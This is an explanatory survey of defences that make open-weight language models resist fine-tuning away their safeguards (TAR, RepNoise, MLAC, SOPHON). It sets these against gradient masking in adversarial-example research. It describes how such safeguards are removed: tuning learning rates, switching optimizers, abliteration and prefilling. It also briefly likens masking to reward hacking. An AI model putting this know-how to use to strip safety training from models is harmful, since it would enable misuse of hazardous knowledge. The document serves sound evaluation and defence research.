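# Gradient masking and genuine fine-tuning resistance in tamper-resistant models

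## What it means for a model to resist fine-tuning

An open-weight model is a language model whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and alter. These are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Before releasing such a model, developers often train it to decline dangerous requests or try to remove dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of new examples, can easily undo that work. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make later fine-tuning fail, or at least become much harder. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) was an early paper that aimed to make safety mechanisms hard to undo even for someone who has the parameters.

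Several such defences did well in their developers' own tests but failed when other people fine-tuned the same models with different settings. Researchers have since disagreed about how much these defences ever resisted fine-tuning. A defence may have blocked only the training methods its developers tried, leaving the model easy to make harmful by other methods. Researchers call this gradient masking, a term from earlier work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a model to make errors.

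### Why open weights raise the problem

A company that serves a model from its own computers can undo a bad update. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, where OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI has no such option for gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. The developer of an open model cannot patch the copies already in circulation or watch how people use them. Users can also switch off any filter that ships with the model, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights.

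*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the defence TAR, describes a defender who releases a model with a safeguard and an adversary who then tries to remove it, with full access to the weights and limited computing power. Any change the adversary makes to the weights or to the model's internal activations is tampering. The defender acts once, and the attacker then controls every later update, can read the published defence, and can start again from the same file after a failed run. According to *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a realistic threat model must let the attacker choose the hyperparameters, which are the settings of a training run, within some training budget. If the attacker tries fifty settings and only one removes the safeguard, the defence has still failed.

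The safeguard is usually either refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place, or unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge so that the model can give little help even if it complies. Tamirisa and colleagues measured refusal by how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around it) succeed after tampering. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert-level biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, while Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 70.5% on the biosecurity questions with no defence. Relearning is when fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's score back towards its old level.

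### What happens in a fine-tuning run

Training requires a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that together give the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. An optimizer is a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, repeatedly multiplies the gradient by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights.

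Most language-model training uses a more elaborate optimizer than plain gradient descent, such as Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014). Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first average by the square root of the second. This gives each parameter its own step size. If every gradient becomes a hundred times larger, the factor cancels and the steps stay the same, so the learning rate alone roughly limits how far a parameter can move in one step.

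The learning rate is the most important setting in what follows. A rate that is too low barely moves the weights in the time available, while one that is too high makes each step overshoot and can make the loss explode. The right value depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko et al., 2026) cites the classical result that the best rate scales inversely with the largest curvature in any direction.

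Curvature changes during a training run, which is one reason to use warmup, the practice of raising the learning rate gradually over the first steps. *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025) found that in small language models, curvature starts high and falls roughly in line with the loss early in training, so a rate that is too high at the first step becomes safe later. Warmup may also cause some of this fall in curvature. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) describes how it guides training towards flatter regions, where higher rates are safe.

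Testers also choose which parameters to train. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the existing weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to the model's weight matrices. On GPT-3, *LoRA* (2021) reported a 10,000-fold cut in trainable parameters. In a sweep over nine models, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that LoRA recovered a median 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, but its best learning rate was about 33 times higher. A tester who reuses the full fine-tuning rate for LoRA could easily conclude that LoRA does not work on a given model.

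Such mistakes are common even in work on models that weren't built to resist fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues surveyed 64 papers on variants of LoRA and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned nine of the variants properly, the best result for each was within 1–2% of plain LoRA's, and most of the claimed differences disappeared.

Fine-tuning results also depend partly on chance. A random seed sets arbitrary details of a run, such as the order of the examples, so careful experimenters repeat each run with several seeds. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on a prompt-safety classifier, using 15 seeds for each. Full fine-tuning averaged 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%, but five of the LoRA runs scored at least as high as the worst full fine-tuning run. Changing LoRA's learning rate shifted its score by far more than that two-point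 gap, from above 86% at half the planned rate to 68% at five times the planned rate.

Both effects show up in attacks on safeguards. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several unlearned models at different learning rates and recorded the number of steps and the final score on the biosecurity part of WMDP. One model, GradDiff-WMDP, reached only 44% after 510 steps at the lowest rate, but 62% in about 50 steps at thirty times that rate. At a rate in between, the count was 223 steps, plus or minus 248, a spread too large for the figure to be very informative. Tests at only the lowest rate would have made this model seem fairly resistant.

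### Resistance as a ratio of costs

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an early attempt to define what a defence should achieve, distinguishes strong resistance from weak. Resistance is strong if no number of training steps takes the model past a set threshold of harm, and weak if passing the threshold takes more steps than the attacker can run. Only weak resistance looks attainable by ordinary training. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make the process onerous.

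Resistance therefore depends on how much training an attacker needs, which varies with the attack. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single attack, specified by the parameters it trains, its optimizer and its learning-rate rule. The paper counts the steps until the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a chosen threshold, and sets the count to infinity if it never does. For a family of attacks, it takes the smallest count that any member achieves. A lower bound on that count applies to every attack in the family, while a bound for one attack may not apply to a slightly different one.

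A ratio follows naturally. Let C(θ, F) be the lowest cost at which any attack in the family F turns the weights θ into a model that is both harmful and still capable. Then

**resistance against F = C(defended weights, F) ÷ C(undefended weights, F)**

A ratio of 1 means that the defence adds no resistance. Resistance is genuine if the ratio stays well above 1 when F contains every attack within the stated budget. It is masked if the ratio is high for the optimizers and settings tested but close to 1 when the attacker may choose freely. Suppose fine-tuning breaks an undefended model in 20 steps, and the fastest attack in the developer's tests needs 2,000 steps on the defended one. The ratio is 100. If an outsider then finds a setting that needs only 25 steps on the defended model, and no attack takes fewer than 20 on the undefended one, the ratio falls to 1.25. The developer measured the tested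 attacks accurately but was wrong to conclude that the resistance was genuine. Intermediate cases are also possible. A defence with a tested ratio of 100 and a true ratio of 5 would still be useful, but far weaker than the tests suggested.

The words "still capable" rule out a trivial solution. Tamirisa and colleagues observe that a defender could get strong resistance by overwriting the weights with noise, but the model would then be useless. The attacker also needs the model to stay capable, because a model that has lost its harmful knowledge along with its refusals is of little use to them.

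The right undefended baseline depends on the type of defence. For refusal, the natural choice is the same model with ordinary safety training. For unlearning, the original model already has the knowledge, so attacking it takes no effort and the ratio of defended to undefended effort is meaningless. A fairer baseline is a model that has gone through ordinary unlearning with no attempt to make it last. Testers should also tune the attack for both models, since a poorly tuned attack on the baseline makes the defence look worse than it is.

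Counting training steps is a convenient but incomplete way to measure an attacker's effort. An attacker may transform the weights before the first step, and Rosati and colleagues note that any guarantee about the compute an attack requires has to specify that work separately. Failed runs also cost money, but mainly for the first person to find a setting that works, because others can skip the search if that person publishes it.

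A high ratio also doesn't make an attack expensive by itself, because a genuine hundredfold increase on a few cents is only a few dollars. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, multiplies the cost per step by the number of steps to estimate that 10,000 steps on a relatively small model cost about $200. Casper and colleagues likewise warn that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

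The cost of training a comparable model from scratch also limits the ratio's numerator, however good the defence is, because anyone who can afford that doesn't need the defended weights. For this reason, Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of the original training compute. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also exclude distillation, which means training another model to imitate the protected model's outputs. These exclusions are reasonable, but with them, "resistant" always means "resistant up to some budget".

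Testing can only lower an estimate of a model's resistance. Each successful attack proves that breaking the model takes no more resources than that attack used. Because a failed attack proves almost nothing about untried attacks, confidence has to come from a broad search unless there is a mathematical bound covering the whole family of attacks. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore advises testers to sweep the learning rate from too low for the model to learn anything to high enough to ruin it. It also asks defenders to attempt adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of how the defence works.

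### An example with one weight

A model with a single weight w and the loss ½aw² shows how a defence can look perfect and do nothing. The loss is a parabola with its lowest point at w = 0, which stands for the harmful model that the attacker wants. The slope at w is aw, where the constant a is the curvature. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces w by w − ηaw, so every step multiplies w by 1 − ηa. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) uses this calculation to derive the stability limit. If a is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1 and the run diverges.

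If the undefended model has a = 10 and the attacker uses η = 0.1, the factor 1 − ηa is 0 and the attack succeeds in one step. If the defender raises a to 1,000, the factor becomes 1 − 100 = −99, so a run that starts at w = 1 goes to −99, then to 9,801, then to −970,299. A tester who kept η = 0.1 would report failure no matter how many steps they ran. But with η = 0.001 the factor is 0 again and the attack succeeds in one step. The measured resistance is therefore infinite if the tester tries only η = 0.1, but 1 if the attacker can choose any learning rate.

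Other optimizers would have exposed the defence without any tuning. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature, so it reaches w = 0 in one step whatever the value of a. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests this method as an adaptive attack on defences that assume gradient methods. Adam needs more than one step, but from the same starting point it takes practically the same path for a = 1,000 as for a = 10, because it divides out the gradients' scale.

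Resistance is harder to overcome when the model has two weights and the defender raises the curvature to 1,000 for one but leaves it at 10 for the other. An attacker using a single learning rate must keep it below 0.002 for the steep weight to converge, and at that rate the error in the shallow weight shrinks by less than 2% per step. Even at the best constant rate, gradient descent needs about 230 steps to cut both errors a hundredfold, compared with one step in the one-weight case. This is genuine resistance against attackers who must keep the rate constant. It mostly disappears if they can change the rate, because one step at 0.001 brings the steep weight's error to zero and a second step at 0.1 does the same for the shallow weight. Raising the rate in this way is a simple form of warmup.

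In real networks, no weight is exactly zero, so the two-step trick would not work as cleanly. Training that starts to diverge can also recover. When Cohen and colleagues trained networks past the stability limit, the weights began to oscillate and the loss spiked, but the curvature then hovered near 2/η and the loss kept falling, unevenly, over longer stretches.

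## Gradient masking in research on adversarial examples, 2017 to 2022

Attacking an image classifier resembles fine-tuning, except that the attacker changes the pixels of the input and keeps the model's weights fixed. The attacker uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to make the correct label less likely. In both cases, a defence can make the gradient less useful without removing the solution the attacker is looking for. Researchers working on images encountered this problem years before the tamper-resistant language models of 2024, and they developed tests for it that partly apply to those models.

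The attacker has to keep the altered image close enough to the original that the correct label stays the same. Usually, no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε, commonly 0.031 on a colour scale from 0 to 1, which people can hardly see. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by ε in one step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute these gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly.

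### Masking that a model learns

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016; conference version April 2017) gave the name gradient masking to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image by finding the most similar training examples. Its output jumps from one label to another, so an attacker has no gradient to follow, but images that fool a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original too.

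"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" (2017) describes an attack that doesn't need the target's gradients. The attacker asks the target to label a set of synthetic images, trains a substitute model on those labels, and makes adversarial examples against the substitute. The paper tests this attack on a model adversarially trained with ε = 0.15. At an attack strength of 0.4, images made using the model's own gradients fooled it 43% of the time, while images made using the substitute fooled it 71% of the time. An attacker with the weights can do everything that an attacker without them can, so the direct attack must have missed existing adversarial examples.

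When Papernot and colleagues trained the model with ε = 0.3, the order reversed, at 30% for the direct attack and 10% for the substitute. They concluded that defending against larger changes was more promising. But both attacks used the fast gradient sign method, which the model was trained against, so the results are fairly weak evidence of real protection.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that training against a single-step attack can reach a low loss in two ways. The model may become robust, or the loss surface may bend so sharply around each image that a single gradient gives the wrong direction. They tested a photograph classifier from an earlier project that had been trained this way. The single-step attack gave it an error rate of 26.6%, not far above its 22.0% on unaltered photographs. When they added a small random step before computing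 the gradient, the error rate rose to 64.8%. An attack that took two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random first step was more useful than one that followed the gradient. The gradients close to each image were nevertheless larger, on average, than in an ordinary model.

Adversarial examples made on this classifier were also unusually weak against undefended models, which suggests that training had made the attack worse. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its objective in a way that its designer didn't intend. They reduced the problem by taking some of the training attacks from other, fixed models, which the model in training cannot influence. A model can learn the same bad solution whenever it trains against attacks that depend on its own gradients, including simulated fine-tuning runs.

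### Obfuscated gradients

Other defences mask gradients by design rather than through learning. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner called this "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and described three types: shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step that is not differentiable. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually doesn't change the string, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attackers left the model itself unchanged but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to compute gradients. Accuracy under attack fell from the reported 50% to 0%. A version that added adversarial training fell from 80% to 30%, which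 is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

Defences that use randomness can produce stochastic gradients. One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice could be wrong for the next. Its designers had tried an attack on a small, fixed set of random choices, which left accuracy at 32.8%, and had dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws and reduced accuracy to 0%.

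Gradients vanish or explode when a defence runs many computations in sequence, because the slopes of all the stages multiply. A hundred stages with a slope of 0.9 each give a total slope of about 0.00003, and a hundred with a slope of 1.1 give almost 14,000. PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean up an image before classifying it, had this problem. Attackers got round it by computing gradients as if the clean-up left the image unchanged, and accuracy fell from 46% to 9%. Attackers can also avoid differentiating through the clean-up by searching only among images that it does leave unchanged.

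Athalye and colleagues examined these defences in a case study of ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They included every accepted defence that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. This excluded two papers with proofs, as well as *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, which claimed only black-box security. Seven of the nine remaining defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% within the distance limits that the defences' own designers had set. They partly broke the seventh, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The count is slightly harsh, because one of the six was presented as a way to study adversarial examples and not as a defence.

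The attacks could not disprove the claims made for the other two defenses, which both used adversarial training. The better one was trained against a strong iterative attack instead of a single-step one, and it kept 47% accuracy under attack. Training against simulated attacks can therefore produce real robustness if the simulated attack is strong enough.

### The warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence is masking gradients:

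- Single-step attacks work better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with no distance limit don't reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A looser distance limit doesn't raise the success rate.

In each case, an attack with more freedom or information does no better than one with less, which shouldn't happen if the stronger attack is working properly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for attacks with a very loose limit. Changing each pixel by up to 0.5 can turn any image solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that distance. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) used comparisons of this kind to sort a set of models and found signs of masking in two published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and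 Feature Scatter.

A defence can also mask gradients and still provide some genuine robustness. In *Defense Through Diverse Directions*, Bender, Li and colleagues (2020) interpret high accuracy against white-box attacks, combined with only fair accuracy against black-box attacks, as a mixture of masking and genuine improvement. They also warn that the two are difficult to tell apart.

Gradient masking can also distort measures that don't involve an attack. CLEVER is a score that estimates how large a change to its input a model can withstand, and *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) found that masking can make this estimate too high. The paper defines masking broadly enough to include a poorly conditioned Hessian, meaning that the loss curves far more steeply in some directions than in others. The earlier example with two weights, one steep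 and one shallow, was a small case of this.

Passing all five tests is weak evidence that a defence is sound. Athalye and colleagues had said that the signs might not cover every case, but later papers often treated the absence of the signs as proof of soundness. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and learns how much to add. Its developers had reported that it showed none of the signs.

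Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training on image classifiers with and without the noise. At the larger of two distance limits, a standard network without noise kept 50.9% accuracy against a ten-step attack, while one version with noise kept 60.6%, an apparent gain of almost ten points. When they averaged the attack's gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy version's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Averaging brought every variant they tested below its baseline, although some kept a small advantage against the weaker single-step attack.

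The defence probably passed because noise makes each gradient less accurate without pointing it in a consistently wrong direction. Attacks with many steps still beat attacks with one, and gradients still beat random guesses, so the attacks keep their expected order even though all of them are too weak. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged gradients to the tests, but they say this may not catch every case either.

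### Why an adaptive attack may still be too weak

Carlini and colleagues had already called their own, much longer checklist neither necessary nor sufficient. They expected that some useless defences would pass every item, and some of the strongest known defences did not pass every item. Their main advice was to ask which attack could defeat the defence being tested and then try it. Default attack settings are a poor guide because earlier researchers chose them for other defences, and a different setting can change the success rate tenfold. They also warned against testing only with the attack used in training, since the defence may have adapted only to that attack.

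Some of their checks are easy to run. Testers can double the number of attack steps and see whether the attack improves, or run it on a similar model without the defence to confirm that the attack works. They should also keep the best attack for each image, instead of picking the one attack with the best average over all the images.

Within a year or so most researchers had adopted adaptive attacks, but this didn't solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from three leading conferences, nearly all of which had come with an adaptive evaluation. They got past all thirteen with attacks that used only known techniques and were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. The original evaluations had failed because of how the designers applied the available tools.

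Two of the cases bear directly on fine-tuning. The first, a defence called k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Its designers intended this to ruin the gradients, and tiny changes to an image did make the loss jump abruptly. They reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Their attacks had run for only 20 to 40 steps, but running 400 didn't help much because the loss fluctuated without reliably improving, so more steps with the same optimizer would have been a poor test of the defence. The attack that worked averaged gradients over many randomly shifted copies of the image and reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

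In the other case, the designers' own attack code was at fault. It used the gradient at its original size, whereas the standard attack uses only its sign. A confident classifier can have gradients 100,000 times smaller than an uncertain one, so the attack barely changed the input. At one setting it succeeded 8.5% of the time, while an attack using a loss with steadier gradients succeeded more than 32% of the time. Similarly, fine-tuning barely changes a model's weights when the learning rate is far too low.

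Tramèr and colleagues end with what they call an informal no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. A fixed set of tests therefore can't establish that a defence is robust. They also don't treat every reduction in accuracy as a complete break. For a detector trained on adversarial examples, they lowered accuracy from 30% to 11% and thought a better attack was unlikely to lower it much further. The defence was simple and showed no sign of masking, and extra steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only about one more percentage point.

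### Translating the signs from inputs to weights

One can adapt the five signs to fine-tuning by replacing steps on an image with training steps, and the distance limit with a limit on compute and data, although none of the signs carries over exactly.

A very short fine-tuning run is the nearest equivalent of a single-step attack. If 20 steps recover more of a blocked behaviour than 2,000 steps with the same settings, the longer run has gone wrong, because the attacker could have stopped at step 20. Testers will notice this only if they score the model during the run as well as at the end. The loss curve is also worth watching, since Carlini and colleagues say that it should mostly fall, and suggest smaller steps if it doesn't. The loss spikes that occur when people fine-tune TAR are one such warning sign.

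The equivalent of a black-box attack is any method that defeats the safeguard without using the defended model's gradients. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that such methods work against current defences. It tested abliteration, which suppresses the internal direction associated with refusing, and prefilling, which supplies the start of the model's answer. Fine-tuning can in principle reach any set of weights, so if an edit that takes little compute works and fine-tuning fails, the optimizer has failed to find a solution it could have reached. Prefilling is weaker evidence of masking because it leaves the weights unchanged and mainly shows that the model still has the knowledge.

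Removing the distance limit corresponds to fine-tuning without a budget. With enough data and time, an attacker could train the network again from scratch, so an attack that fails however long it runs suggests a bad optimizer or bad settings. Loosening the limit corresponds to allowing more steps or data, which can never worsen the attacker's best result. A score that stays flat over a wide range of budgets is suspicious but not conclusive, because the training data may not contain what the model lacks.

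Random sampling is the hardest test to adapt to fine-tuning, because nobody will find a harmful but capable model by drawing billions of weights at random. A more practical version is to draw the training settings at random, or to shift the weights slightly before training, much as Tramèr and colleagues did with pixels in 2017. If a shift that has no effect by itself makes fine-tuning succeed, the defence probably depended on starting weights that were hard to train from.

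### Where the analogy fails

The largest difference is what limits the attacker. Athalye and colleagues say that it makes no sense to restrict an image attacker's computing power, because a model that takes ten seconds to fool is no more robust than one that takes one second. For open-weight models, making an attack take ten times as much computation is the kind of benefit a defence is meant to provide. Accordingly, Tamirisa and colleagues' main claim for TAR is that its safeguards survive hundreds of training steps.

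An adversarial example either exists within the distance limit of an image or it doesn't, and a defence that only makes it harder to find is masking. A harmful version of a model's weights always exists, so its existence can't show whether a defence works. An uneven loss surface that counts as masking for images could therefore be genuine resistance for weights, provided that an attacker can't overcome it with any optimizer or settings within their resources.

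An adversarial image only has to produce the wrong label, but a fine-tuned model must also stay capable. This can explain some cases where a stronger attack appears to do worse than a weaker one. For example, a higher learning rate may do worse because it ruins the model's capabilities, not because the defence masks gradients.

Evidence is also harder to collect for fine-tuning resistance, because a tester can attack one image classifier on thousands of separate images, while each fine-tuning run produces a single altered model. *Position* (2025) argues that problems in adversarial machine learning are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than for earlier systems, and uses models meant to resist fine-tuning as one of its case studies.

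Fine-tuning can also teach a model new information, whereas an attack on an image leaves the classifier unchanged. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) points out that information recovered by an attack may have survived unlearning or may have come from the attack itself. A tester can check by running the same fine-tuning on a comparable model that never had the information. If that model learns it just as fast, the attack's success is not evidence that the defended model had retained it.

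## Training models against simulated fine-tuning, 2023 to 2024

Athalye and colleagues examined nine image defences in 2018, and the two that held up both used adversarial training, which trains a model against simulated attacks. Researchers have since tried the same approach against fine-tuning. In the inner loop, they simulate an attack by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the model. The outer loop then changes the original weights so that a similar attack will be less effective. The technique comes from meta-learning, which is normally used for the opposite purpose, to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly.

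### Starting weights that are no better than random ones

*Self-Destructing Models*, which appeared as a preprint in 2022 and at a conference in 2023, judges a released model by comparing it with an untrained one. If an attacker could do equally well by starting from random weights, the released model gives them no help. For an attacker with n training examples, the paper measures the help as

**help(n) = best result from the released weights − best result from random weights**

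where "best" means the best that the attacker can get with a fixed budget for trying different settings. A perfect defence brings this number to zero or below. The paper also defines a version that counts computing power instead of data, but it leaves that version for later work.

The paper's defence is called meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. In the inner loop, a copy of the model trains for K steps on the task that the developer wants to block. The outer loop then updates the original weights θ with a learning rate η:

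**θ ← θ − η∇(loss on the desired task − average loss on the blocked task during the attack)**

The update makes the model better at the desired task and the simulated attack less successful. MLAC also adjusts the simulated attacker's learning rate and output layer to make the attack as effective as possible. In a task with only two possible answers, the model could raise the attacker's loss by always giving the wrong answer, but a real attacker would swap the labels. MLAC therefore rescales the simulated attacker's outputs as favourably as it can before computing the loss.

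The researchers tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. They wanted the model to identify each person's profession but not their gender. They replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their", because otherwise even a network with random weights could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The attacker had 50 attempts at choosing the learning rate, the batch size (the number of examples per step), the number of steps and which layers to freeze. It could also use the evaluation data to pick the best attempt, which gave it an unrealistic advantage.

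Even so, the blocked model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a random network did, no matter how much data it was trained on. An older method that is essentially MLAC without the inner loop had no visible effect. Simulating 16 steps was enough to produce near-random results, even though the attacker could train for up to 1,000.

This was a fairly demanding test for such an early paper, but it doesn't rule out gradient masking. According to the paper, MLAC leaves the weights near a poor local optimum for the blocked task, where every small change increases the loss even though much better solutions exist elsewhere. That is close to the definition of masking. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might escape by resetting part of the network, but argue that this would lose some of the value of the original training. Whether the resistance is genuine therefore depends on how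 much of the network an attacker has to reset, which the researchers did not measure.

### SOPHON and RepNoise

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the two-loop approach to larger image models. It alternates between two kinds of update. One simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on a blocked task and changes the starting weights so that the fine-tuned model performs worse on that task. The other is ordinary training, which keeps the model good at its original task. The simulated attacks covered a wide range of learning rates and batch sizes but always used Adam.

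Deng and colleagues also had to replace cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and its gradient with respect to the model's raw outputs grows with the error. This helps when training a model to be right, but when the aim is to make it wrong, each update makes the next one larger and training often diverges. They instead minimised −log(1 − p), whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the model becomes more wrong.

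In their main test, Deng and colleagues took a classifier trained on ten kinds of photograph and protected it against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, on which guessing scores 10%. After 20 epochs (passes over the data), the protected model reached between 10.4% and 15.2%, depending on which layers the attacker reset and trained. A model trained from scratch reached 62.7%, and the unprotected model reached about 85% when the attacker trained all its layers. Protection reduced accuracy on the original task only from 99.6% to 96.2%. They concluded that attackers would have no reason to use the protected model.

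Those attacks used momentum, a form of gradient descent that applies the same learning rate to every weight. When Deng and colleagues switched to optimizers that adapt the step size for each weight, accuracy began to rise. After they extended these runs by 30 epochs, the protected model reached 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, both more than ten percentage points better than training from scratch. A third optimizer, Adagrad, averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points, so accuracy probably rose in some runs and stayed low in others.

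The same protected model therefore looks almost impossible to fine-tune with momentum but only slow to fine-tune with Adam. Deng and colleagues estimate the slowdown at roughly tenfold, with fine-tuning taking 40 to 50 epochs instead of 3 or 4. That would be useful if it were real, but they did not search for the fastest attack, so the true figure could be much lower. The simulated attacks also used Adam, and training against 50 steps of it delayed a longer Adam run without stopping it.

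RepNoise, also from 2024, does not simulate an attack at all. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, start from evidence that ordinary safety training leaves a model's internal representations of harmful text largely intact. A representation here is the set of activations that a layer produces for a piece of text. If the harmful representations are still there, a little fine-tuning can put them back to use. RepNoise tries to destroy them by minimising

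**loss on harmless text + α × (distance of harmful representations from random noise) − β × loss on harmful text**

where α and β set the weight of each part. The noise term applies to every layer. If a layer's activations look like random noise whatever the harmful text, they carry no information about it, and an attacker has to train the model to represent that text again.

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7b-chat, an open-weight model from Meta, by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. They scored the results with a classifier that rates harmfulness from 0 to 1. In all but the weakest attack, the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, while the RepNoise model's score never exceeded 0.13. Without the noise term, scores were at least 0.64 in the same attacks. The defence had no effect when they froze the model's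 earliest layers while applying it. They took this as evidence that the defence must change the network through its whole depth.

Their appendix, however, reports attacks that defeated the defence. An attack at about four times the highest of the three learning rates raised the score to 0.74, as high as in the undefended model. At the highest of the three rates, training for two epochs instead of one also succeeded. The defence depended heavily on the random seed. At that same rate, a model defended with one seed withstood three epochs, while another seed's model failed after one. Because of this sensitivity, Rosati and colleagues did not report averages over seeds.

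At two other learning rates within the range of the main tests, the defended model scored zero because its output was no longer fluent. This counts as resistance, but it suggests that fine-tuning was damaging the model, not that the model lacked the information it needed. Other evaluators later defeated RepNoise with modest changes of their own.

### How TAR works

TAR combines an initial step similar to RepNoise with simulated attacks like those in MLAC. To remove knowledge of a hazardous subject, Tamirisa and colleagues first apply a safeguard they call random mapping. They assign a fixed random vector to each token (a word or piece of a word) and train the model so that its activations on hazardous text point towards those vectors. They also train it on harmless text in the ordinary way to limit the damage to other abilities. This safeguard doesn't have to resist fine-tuning by itself.

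The second phase is the meta-learning. At each outer step, TAR picks a simulated attacker, fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, and measures how the attacked copy behaves on hazardous text that the attacker did not train on. It changes the starting weights θ to minimise

**λ₁ × (average tamper-resistance loss after an attack) + λ₂ × retain loss**

The tamper-resistance loss is low when the attack has failed. The retain loss combines the ordinary language-model loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those of a frozen earlier copy. The main biosecurity model used λ₁ = 4 and λ₂ = 1 and trained for 750 outer steps.

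To minimise this exactly, TAR would have to calculate how each starting weight affects the result of the whole attack. Suppose the attack is one step of gradient descent on the attacker's loss, with learning rate η, and ends at the weights θ′. By the chain rule, the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss with respect to the starting weights is

**(I − ηH) × (gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at θ′)**

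where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the attacker's loss, which describes its curvature. A 64-step attack contributes 64 such factors, each with its own H. This is too expensive for a model with 8 billion weights, so TAR leaves the factors out. It treats the total change made by the attack as a fixed amount added to θ, computes the gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it directly to the starting weights. Researchers call this a first-order or straight-through approximation. Athalye and colleagues used the same shortcut in their attack on PixelDefend.

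The missing factors describe how a different starting point would have changed the attack's path. Without them, TAR's update contains no information about curvature, so it doesn't directly push the model toward a steep or misleading loss surface. Repeated updates may still produce such a surface if attacks tend to fail there.

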